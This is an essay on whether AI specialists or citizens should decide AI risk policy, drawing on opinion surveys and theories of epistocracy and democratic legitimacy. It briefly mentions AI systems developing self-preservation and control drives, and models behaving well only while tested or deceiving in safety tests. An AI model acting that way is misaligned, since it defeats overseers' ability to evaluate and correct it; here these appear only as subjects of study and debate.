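# Expert authority and democratic legitimacy in AI risk policy

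## Where experts and the public disagree about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk policy consists of the rules governments use to try to limit the harm AI systems may cause. The harms range from lost jobs and false information to terrorist attacks and, in the most pessimistic view, the loss of human control over AI. Writing these rules requires technical knowledge that few people have, as well as a decision about how much danger a whole population should live with, and for what gain. When the people who study or build AI disagree with the wider public, someone's judgment has to prevail, and political theorists have long disagreed about whose it should be.

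Their dispute is older than AI and has its own vocabulary. In a *technocracy*, technical experts make policy decisions or effectively settle them, for example through an agency that ministers seldom overrule. In an *epistocracy*, the law gives more political power to people who rank as more knowledgeable, for example by granting graduates a second vote. *Democratic legitimacy* is a decision's claim to acceptance by the people subject to it, based on their having had an equal say, directly or through representatives they can hold to account. An *instrumental justification* defends a way of making decisions by the quality of its results, as when someone defends independent central banks by pointing to low inflation. A *procedural justification* defends it by its fairness, whatever the results, so someone who argues procedurally for equal votes will still do so after voters choose badly.

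Disagreements also differ in whether they concern *risk assessment*, which is estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, or *risk acceptance*, which is deciding whether the risk is worth running. Two people may agree that a new AI model has a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody start an epidemic but disagree about whether its medical uses justify taking that chance. Expertise plainly bears on the estimate, but it is much harder to say whether it gives anyone authority over the decision to accept the risk. Surveys seldom separate the two, so it is worth checking the wording of each question before concluding that experts and the public disagree about risk.

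### A wide gap on benefits, a narrow one on regulation

The fullest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also much more likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47% against 11%) and to think AI would benefit them personally (76% against 24%).

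The size of the gap depends on the subject. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, breaks down Pew's figures in its chapter on public opinion. On medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. On the economy, the shares were 69% and 21%. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections.

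Experts and the public have similar views on regulation. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. More than half of each group (57% of experts and 55% of the public) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Similar shares were also highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about biased decisions (55% of each). But 56% of the public was highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts.

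The agreement on regulation may be weaker than it looks. Respondents chose a general direction rather than a specific rule, and their reasons could have been quite different. People who expect great gains from AI may want regulation to protect those gains, while people who expect few may want it because they see little to lose. A bill with stated costs could divide them again. The public's view is also not always so firm. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which polls in all 50 states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were not sure.

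Opinion about the pace of AI is more settled. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, although 16% of respondents said they were not sure. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026).

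*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) found that Americans favored slowing AI development but not halting it. Anthropic (2026), a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and asked them to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity. Of those surveyed, 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development. These polls did not include a sample of experts, so they show how cautious the public is but not whether experts are less cautious.

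The newest survey to ask experts and the public the same questions is also Anthropic's. It covers what AI will be able to do, which is only one part of a risk assessment. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, both from August 2026, and reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today.

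Some of the gap may come from the method. As Park explains, the adults belonged to an online panel that people join by choice, and between 12% and 21% of them, depending on the question, answered "don't know." The analysts excluded those answers. Employees couldn't choose "don't know," though they could skip a question. When the pollster repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. A difference of around 50 points is too large to come from panel design alone.

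Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, which suggests that employees and the public reason similarly about how automation affects unemployment. They differ in their assessment of how soon AI will do more of people's work.

Forecasts from a broader group of experts lean the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, compared the panel with the public on 68 forecasts. Stanford HAI reports that the experts consistently predicted faster progress. For instance, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Which group's forecasts are more accurate is a separate question. Together with Pew's results, these forecasts show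 that the American public expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do and also expects less good to come of it. This is odd, since one might expect people who predict slower progress to fear the technology less.

### Which experts?

Pew's experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at any of 21 AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024 and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and experts did not need to have studied the dangers of AI to qualify. Pew could not weight the answers to match the whole population of AI experts because there are no reliable figures on it, and McClain and colleagues warn that the results represent only the experts who replied.

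The experts who replied disagreed among themselves. Among men, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% among women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A sample with more women or more academics would therefore have given a different picture of expert opinion.

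Experts recruited in a different way can have views closer to the public's. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report a May 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. They compare the poll with their earlier report on the views of technology pioneers, policymakers and scholars, and conclude that the public shares some of those experts' core concerns. The comparison is loose, but these experts sound much more worried than Pew's.

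Experts disagree widely among themselves about catastrophic risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites two well-known AI researchers as the extremes: Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom), at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers, graduate students and safety researchers (who work on keeping AI systems under control).

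Their answers clustered around two views of AI. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. Future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is mostly overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anyone intending it. Views varied by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated scored 3.57 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the skeptics also took the subject seriously.

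Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's own experiment also fits poorly with this explanation. Each respondent read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other new technology, and opinions barely moved. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so skeptics could call them uninformed too.

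The sample is small and should not carry much weight. Field estimates that about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship program where Field did the research. The survey is better evidence that the two pictures exist than of exactly how far apart they are.

### What "follow the experts" would mean

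Either experts or the public can therefore be the more cautious group. On jobs and general benefits, Pew's experts are less cautious than the public, and the political question is whether citizens may refuse or slow a technology that most people who work on it think will do good. On loss of control, some experts are probably more cautious. Anthropic's respondents in 2025 cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism as worries more often than AI "going rogue," which is close to what Field's safety researchers fear most. The question here is whether experts may impose burdens, such as a long wait for useful products, to prevent a harm that citizens rank lower.

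Experts and the public can also lean the same way while the government does not. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the AP-NORC result and notes that leaders of frontier developers had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump had resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. Company leaders are experts with a large stake in the outcome, so their agreement with the public is weak evidence about the merits of a slowdown. The episode does show that the public can express its views through polls or through the people it elects, and that the two may conflict.

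The choice of experts matters as much as the choice between experts and citizens. The last column of the table below is inferred from each group's answers, not voted for by its members.

| Who "the experts" are | What they answered | What following them would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's conference authors and presenters | 56% expect a positive impact; 56% fear too little regulation | Welcome AI, under stricter rules |
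| Safety researchers in Field's survey | Most want human-surpassing AI "eventually, but not soon" | Delay the most capable systems |
| Industry professionals in Field's survey | On average, lean towards calling catastrophic risks overstated | Put present harms first |
| Anthropic's staff | 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 | Prepare early for rapid change |

A minister who promises to follow the experts must still choose which experts to follow, and technical knowledge can't settle that choice. Public opinion offers only partial guidance. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%) and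 Congress (24%). People may distrust AI companies but still think nobody else understands the technology, or the two questions may have prompted different reactions.

Four positions on who should prevail have serious defenders. Some argue that experts should have the final say, because mistakes about a dangerous technology are too harmful to leave the decision to people who do not understand it. Others argue that citizens have a right to decide, because those who must live with a risk deserve an equal say in accepting it, however little they know. Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions, also side with citizens, arguing that many ordinary judges can be more accurate than a few experts. A fourth group argues that experts should assess the risks and citizens or their representatives should decide which ones to accept.

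## The case for giving experts the final say

The oldest argument for rule by experts compares governing to other skilled work. In the *Republic*, Plato likened democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. He wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. Modern epistocrats seldom go that far, but their reasoning usually has the same structure:

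1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Knowing better justifies having power over people who know less.
4. Therefore, the people who know better should have more power.

The philosopher David Estlund, who identified the three premises, accepts the first two but rejects the third, arguing that being an expert does not give anyone authority over others.

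John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), defended a mild version of the third premise. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it better for the person with poorer judgment to do so. He concluded that everyone should have a voice in shared affairs, but not an equal one. Under his scheme of plural voting, almost every adult would have a vote, and foremen, bankers, professionals and graduates would have two or more. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an examination. Mill rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes, except as a stopgap.

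Mill feared that manual workers, who would soon be most of the electorate, would pass laws in the interest of their own class. But he thought the educated might do the same, so he insisted that the extra votes he proposed for them must never allow them to outvote everyone else. The best position for any group, he wrote, was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason." His scheme therefore gives the educated more influence without giving them the final say. Many interpreters have read it as a temporary measure, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this. Mill called equal voting wrong in principle.

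### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, tries to do without the third premise. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from power, which is a weaker claim than that knowledge entitles them to it. His model is the criminal jury. Imagine one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being Muslim. None of these verdicts would bind the defendant, even if it happened to be correct, because the jury reached it in an unacceptable way. Brennan's argument then runs as follows:

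1. Defendants have a right to a competent jury, because a verdict can change their lives and the state imposes it by force.
2. Government decisions can also change people's lives, and the state imposes them by force too.
3. Citizens therefore have a right to competence from officials and from the voters who choose them.
4. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
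5. Universal suffrage therefore violates citizens' rights.

Brennan would let only people who pass a competence exam vote. He grants, for the sake of argument, that this would be unjust, since reasonable people would disagree about what to test. But he argues that voting ages have the same flaw, and that excluding some capable 17-year-olds is not a horrible injustice. He considers an exam about as unjust as a voting age, and therefore less unjust than universal suffrage, which he considers about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

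He is less sure that the exam would produce better government. He cites research suggesting that voters make systematic errors about economics and punish politicians for bad weather. But he admits that a ruling party could use the exam to disenfranchise its opponents, and suggests trying it first in a single US state, such as New Hampshire.

Even if Brennan's argument succeeds, it shows only who should not decide, and it also applies to experts. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ enormously, and nobody has been able to check the methods behind them against past cases. Brennan requires decision-makers to have a reliable way of deciding, even if they don't always decide correctly, and experts may not have one on this question.

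### From voter exams to expert vetoes

Voter exams and plural votes would change AI policy only indirectly. They are designed to select people who know some economics and civics, and those people would still choose between parties rather than rule on particular AI systems.

An *epistocratic veto* is more direct. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) describes the version in Brennan's later book, *Against Democracy*, in which everyone keeps an equal vote but a council of people who have passed a competence test can strike down legislation. The council cannot make laws, issue regulations or appoint officials. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar veto limited to economics, which would let the US Council of Economic Advisers strike down "uneconomical" laws.

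Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* proposes giving experts more power over fewer subjects. In her *limited epistocracy*, an institution rules within a field that is not mainly political, such as public health. Its experts must know things about the field that outsiders could not work out even with time and access to the research. The institution must also have a claim to be believed, and its directives must bind citizens without an elected official's approval. The last condition separates it from an ordinary agency, whose authority comes from elected politicians. Jeffrey imagines merging the US National Weather Service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so that FEMA's powers would take effect automatically when forecasters found an emergency. At present, a president or governor has to declare the emergency first.

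Jeffrey sees a danger in this. During Liberia's Ebola epidemic in 2014, many people refused to follow expert advice that conflicted with their burial customs and religious beliefs. The experts' greater knowledge of the virus did not entitle them to rank bodily health above religious duty. Jeffrey therefore requires directives to offer several options, so that people can comply without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. An institution that limited carbon emissions, for example, could let people choose how to reduce or offset theirs.

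An opt-out would work as a safeguard for some uses of AI. For example, a health authority could let patients choose between an AI diagnosis and a doctor's. It would not work for catastrophic risk, because nobody can opt out of a danger that a single AI model creates for everyone. A regulator could let developers choose between training a smaller model and accepting outside tests, but the people exposed to the risk would still have no choice.

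### Vetoing a training run or a ban

Suppose a country forbids very large training runs, the computations that give AI models their abilities, unless the legislature licenses them. The legislature licenses one in the hope of medical advances, and a council of AI specialists vetoes the license. If legislators put the chance of losing control of the model at one in a million, and the council has good evidence that it is one in a thousand, the veto corrects a factual mistake. The epistocratic argument is strongest in this case. But if both bodies accept the figure of one in a thousand and legislators think the benefits justify the risk, the council is overruling a decision about how much risk to accept. Knowing more about machine learning does not obviously qualify it to do so.

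Now suppose voters ban large training runs in a referendum and the council strikes down the ban because it considers the danger slight. Such a vote is easy to imagine, since most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. If voters acted on a false belief about the danger, the council again has a case for overruling them. If they wanted to protect jobs, or to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, the council's estimate of the danger doesn't address their reasons.

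Brennan's council could only unmake laws, so it could always lift a ban but could stop a training run only where the law already requires permission. In a country without licensing, it could remove limits on AI but never add one. Anyone who wants experts to prevent a catastrophe would have to let them issue orders, as Jeffrey does, and that is much more power than a veto.

Goldstein's *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* examines how the expert council's veto changes behavior once everyone has adjusted to it. In AI policy, legislators might license risky projects more freely because they can leave it to the council to refuse.

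### Why AI might be a favorable case

AI is technically difficult, and some of the most important questions may be beyond even a diligent legislator, such as whether a safety test would catch a model that behaves well only during testing. Jeffrey adds that standing expert institutions can act quickly in emergencies because they already have procedures for solving problems together.

The harm may also be irreversible, in which case voters could not correct the mistake at the next election, as they normally can. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, observes that almost all theories of democracy permit undemocratic procedures when necessary to prevent a sufficiently bad outcome. Even Mill qualified the right to a voice where using it would endanger "the safety of the whole." But irreversibility mostly supports caution. Although a mistaken ban could delay treatments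 and cause deaths, a later legislature could repeal it. Experts therefore have a better claim to stop a training run than to overturn a ban.

Finally, AI may harm people who have no vote where the decision is made, including foreigners, children and future generations. Brennan makes a similar point about children and resident foreigners who suffer from other people's bad votes. A majority of citizens can't consent on their behalf, but neither can a national council of AI specialists. Choosing the council's members for technical knowledge does nothing to ensure that they will care more about outsiders than voters do.

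### Effective altruists on their own technocracy

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, debated technocracy, or rule by experts, in 2021. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) had criticized the methods of existential risk studies, the field concerned with threats such as human extinction. The paper said it was undemocratic to tie a subject that affects all of humanity to the beliefs of a powerful, unrepresentative minority. In response, *Technocracy vs populism* (freedomandutility, 2021), a post on the movement's online forum, suggested that many effective altruists were advocating more technocracy without having thought about it. One commenter, Taymon, admitted drifting from populism to technocracy because like-minded people were technocrats, and freedomandutility admitted doing the same.

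The post's author still favored more technocracy but wanted evidence for it, and offered two rules of thumb. The first gives the public more say when uncertainty is high, because a wider range of views guards against error. The second gives experts more say when some options are far better than others, because a poor choice then does more harm. Existential risks meet both conditions, so the rules conflict. Taymon doubted that social science could settle the question in general and preferred to judge each policy separately.

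A commenter under *Technocracy vs populism* who had worked at a policy think tank argued that experts who lobby governments mostly displace other experts rather than public opinion. The author then stopped regarding the choice between technocracy and populism as crucial for the movement. The commenter may be right about lobbying, but a council with a veto would overrule legislators rather than compete for their attention. A few forum comments also can't show what effective altruists in general believe.

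### Can anyone identify the right experts?

Kogelmann argues that nobody can reliably identify competent people. A competent electorate must not be immoral or corrupt, so its members need good motives as well as knowledge, and no exam can test for motives because people will lie. Substitutes for an exam, such as volunteering, fail too. Even if volunteering were a sign of good character, people who wanted power would start to volunteer once the state gave votes to volunteers, and volunteering would then be weak evidence of character.

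Brennan replies that most people already vote for what they see as the national interest. Kogelmann answers that the studies Brennan cites show only that voters are not narrowly selfish. Some of those studies found that party loyalty and racial prejudice influenced voters' views. An epistocrat could still say that screening out ignorance is better than screening out nothing. Kogelmann accepts that this might be true but thinks there is too little evidence to tell, because a system with fewer kinds of failure can still fail more often.

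Jeffrey's partial answer is that scientific communities already have standards for recognizing experts. These standards help identify technical expertise in AI, although specialists who agree on credentials can still disagree about catastrophe, but they don't help in judging candidates' motives. A seat on a council that could block a multibillion-dollar project would also be worth far more than an extra vote, so people would have more reason to fake the qualities selectors wanted.

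### Are the knowledgeable too unrepresentative?

According to the *demographic objection*, people who pass a test of knowledge may share other traits that make their judgment worse. Brennan himself expected the people who passed a US voter exam today to be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, men were much more likely than women to expect AI to benefit the country, so a mostly male council could be more optimistic than a balanced one without being better informed.

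Kogelmann describes one way to correct for the imbalance, a system called *simulated oracle* in which everyone takes a test and those who pass also vote on behalf of members of their own demographic group who failed. This would not remove biases that come with knowledge itself. Well-informed citizens tend to be more partisan, and some studies find them more prone to defend what they already believe. Gibbons (2022) replies in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* that the people those studies count as knowledgeable may not be the ones an epistocracy would choose. He also suggests giving experts more power only where their influence has reliably improved results. This is sensible, but for now it would deny them extra power over catastrophic AI risk, where they have no such record.

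In the 2025 paper, Gibbons argues that the objection also applies to democracy, because ordinary voters have biases too, and these might outweigh the advantages of including everyone. If the objection means we have no reason to expect better decisions from an epistocracy, we also have no reason to expect them from more democratic central banks or courts. The reply is fair, but it favors whatever institutions already exist, so it gives no reason to put a council above elected legislatures where they now set AI policy.

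### Would an expert council misrule?

Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, grants that such a council might be better at finding effective means to a goal. But a good decision must also be impartial, and he expects a council to do worse at that. Members might knowingly favor themselves or give in to lobbyists, since voters could not remove them. They might also be unfair by accident, because they share a background and know little about other people's lives. Elections only partly solve these problems, but they give rulers a reason to listen to voters.

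Brennan proposes guarding against deliberate misrule with a large council, in which each member has less influence and so less to gain from voting selfishly. Kogelmann cites an experiment in which some people who otherwise voted selfishly voted morally once their chance of deciding the outcome fell to one in eleven. On an AI council of eleven, a member's vote would be decisive whenever the other ten split evenly, which would happen about a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to vote either way. The council would need about 80 members to bring that chance down to one in eleven. Even then, members could form voting blocs, and size alone would not correct a bias they all shared.

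Brennan also points out that courts already strike down laws. Vandamme replies that judges have to justify their rulings by a constitution that others wrote, whereas council members could appeal to their own superior wisdom. He would accept a council that only advised. An AI council could be more like a court if legislators set a maximum level of risk for it to enforce, but then the legislators would have decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

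All three objections concern the failings of human experts. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy would not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to be right than any person or group. The paper still rejects such rule, arguing that a people governed this way would have too little opportunity to achieve anything morally meaningful together.

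## The case that citizens must decide, whatever experts know

A procedural democrat can grant that a council of AI specialists would make better decisions about AI risk than voters or their representatives, and still deny that the council is entitled to rule. On this view, citizens have a right to an equal say, and they keep it even if they use it badly.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to infer that people have a right to rule because they know more, and he objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best what a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so experts who want to rule need a justification other than consent, and knowing best is not enough.

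Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know best how to govern. If knowledge gave them authority, they would have the right to rule everyone else, including people with sensible reasons to doubt the religion. He thinks they would have no such right, and concludes that a justification for power must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A mistaken view can still qualify, but crazy or vicious views do not, so a Nazi's objections don't count. He leaves largely open which views qualify.

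A citizen could reasonably doubt that AI specialists are good judges of what to do about AI. Some have careers that depend on AI's success, and others joined the field because they already feared it. Under Estlund's requirement, such doubts defeat the council's claim to rule even if the council is wiser.

Estlund used the same reasoning in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan, the economist who proposed giving economic advisers a veto. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and that this alone makes it wrong to expect everyone to accept rule by economists. Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us," and that Estlund's requirement comes close to a circular defense of democracy. Other critics have also found the requirement thinly supported. Estlund's *Reply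 to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) acknowledges that David Copp called one of its key features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus called the argument for it "very modest."

### Does the same objection defeat democracy?

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a hard case for Estlund, because few people would deny that education helps. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that a better-educated population would, other things being equal, rule more wisely. But he raises the demographic objection, that biases shared by educated people might cancel out the benefit. An epistocrat could try to correct for this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matched the population in race, class and gender. Estlund answers that citizens could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody can test for or that nobody has thought of yet, and that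 their suspicion can be reasonable even if it is wrong.

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, applies this argument to democracy, noting, like Gibbons, that voters can be biased too. He adds that no objection can be sound if it would rule out every plausible form of government. He thinks the evidence of bias is stronger for voters. Caplan's research suggests that voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labor, and are too pessimistic about the economy. An epistocrat might attribute the public's greater worry about AI and jobs to the same biases, although AI could threaten jobs in ways that earlier machines did not. Mulligan also points out that Louisiana's voters repeatedly elected politicians who supported racial segregation, and suggests that the state's university professors might have passed more just laws.

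Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, reaches a similar conclusion. Votes must be either equal or unequal, so unknown biases count against unequal votes only if there is reason to think they affect equal votes less. Hidden traits could even strengthen the case for epistocracy if, for instance, educated people turned out to be less prejudiced than others. He adds that Estlund's requirement does not protect democracy everywhere. In a country where almost everyone was a Nazi, the majority's objections would not count, and the requirement would not stop the few who were not Nazis from ruling.

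Estlund defends equal voting as the default. Unequal voting permanently subjects some people to others in a way that majority rule does not, and this extra power needs extra justification. Mulligan replies that if all power needs justifying, the default is no government at all. He also notes that unelected officials in US agencies already make binding rules with little voter control.

The critics are right about unknown biases. If mere suspicion of bias can disqualify a council of AI specialists, it can also disqualify the voters who would overrule them. Estlund therefore needs a separate reason to prefer equal votes, and he concedes in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that it would have to be something like fairness or equal respect. But the critics have not shown that knowledge gives experts authority. Mulligan says only that he has removed one objection to epistocracy, and Lippert-Rasmussen also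 rejects the step from knowledge to authority, for a different reason. People may cooperate more willingly with decisions they had a part in. A moderate limit on AI passed by a legislature might then work better than a stricter, wiser one that a council imposed and developers evaded. But this does not give citizens a right to decide, because the argument would fail if people obeyed the council just as readily.

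Two other papers argue against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's requirement. According to *Authority and Expertise*, experts can have authority over people who judge badly only if those people do not have much the same problem when deciding whether to obey. A citizen who can't tell whether an AI model is dangerous may be equally unable to tell which of two specialists to believe when they disagree. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist. This seems true of AI catastrophe, since experts' estimates of its probability differ so widely. Both arguments would weaken if the science of AI risk matured and specialists began to agree.

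### An equal say as a form of respect

Thomas Christiano offers the separate reason for equality that Estlund's argument lacks. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarizes it roughly as follows:

1. A political society should advance its members' interests equally.
2. Its members disagree about which laws would do this.
3. Each member has a fundamental interest in others' respecting his or her judgment about it.
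4. Society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see.
5. They can't see this in the laws themselves, because they disagree about which laws are just, but they can see it in an equal say over those laws.

Christiano calls this *public equality*. It also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources. If a legislature licenses a dangerous AI project after a fair vote, opponents can at least see that their judgment counted for as much as anyone else's. Citizens who lose because a council overrides that vote cannot see this, even if the council is right.

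Estlund doubts that fairness alone can justify democracy. Tossing a coin would also be fair, and much cheaper than an election, but nobody would accept it as a way of making laws. He therefore thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. In the same way, a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials are a reasonably good way of finding out who is guilty. Christiano could reply that a coin toss gives everyone an equal chance but gives nobody's judgment any weight. In *The Principle of Public Equality*, Cerovac still thinks Christiano's own examples depend on good outcomes, and argues that when several procedures are fair, the one with the best results should be legitimate. This argument would not help an expert council unless the council first counted as fair.

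Even a right to an equal say has limits. Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers a more worrying limit. In a democracy, nobody has legal power over others that those others lack over them, and citizens may have a right to this symmetry. But adults also have a right to run their own lives, and parents may still override a young child's choices because the child is much less competent. Estlund asks whether experts could override voters for the same reason, if the gap in competence were large enough. Voters' mistakes also harm other people, which weakens the right to make them. Estlund thinks democrats need to answer this challenge and may be able to. If nearly every competent judge expected an AI system to kill millions and voters were about to license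 it anyway, their equal say would be a poor reason to let them, though AI experts are nowhere near that kind of agreement.

### Why an estimate of risk contains value judgments

Lippert-Rasmussen notes that Estlund's requirement rules out claims to superior wisdom about what ought to be done, but not to superior technical knowledge. Citizens could therefore accept that specialists know more about how AI models behave. But even technical findings can depend on value judgments.

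Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

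Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that the problem arises before scientists reach a conclusion. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting borderline cases as tumors leads to more false alarms, and ignoring them leads to more false reassurance. AI evaluators face a similar choice when a model gives a false answer in a safety test and they must record it as either deception or an ordinary error.

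The logician Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This helps, but the pathologists' choices would already have affected the probability. Even when everyone accepts the same figure, it can't settle the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a project causes a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of halting the project, including the benefits people would give up. If halting removes the danger and people want to minimize the expected cost, they should halt when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when:

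*p* > *C* / *L*

Now suppose that everyone agrees on a risk of 1%, but that they value the loss differently.

| Value of the loss | Halt if the risk exceeds | Decision at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times the cost of halting | 2% | Proceed |
| 200 times the cost of halting | 0.5% | Halt |

Suppose two people accept the same estimate of the risk from AI, but one thinks the loss would be 50 times as bad as halting development and the other thinks it would be 200 times as bad. The first would halt only if the risk were above 2%, and the second would halt if it were above 0.5%, so more research would end their disagreement only if it moved the estimate outside that range. Knowing how to train an AI model does not tell anyone which valuation is right, and this is the best reason to let citizens decide which risks to accept. The estimate still matters, because someone who puts the risk near zero will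 proceed on either valuation, and someone who puts it at 99% will halt on either. While experts disagree this much, the choice of whom to believe can matter more than the choice of values.

### Contested values in existential-risk research

Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk builds contested values into its definition of a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers shaped the field, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more neutrally as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but people with different values will disagree about what that potential is. Journalists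 often report his one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower outcome.

Values also affect the size of the loss. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If all those lives count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives. If only the people alive today count, the expected loss is about eight. An analyst who counts future people will therefore recommend halting projects at far lower levels of risk, and a politician who sees only the recommendation may not know why.

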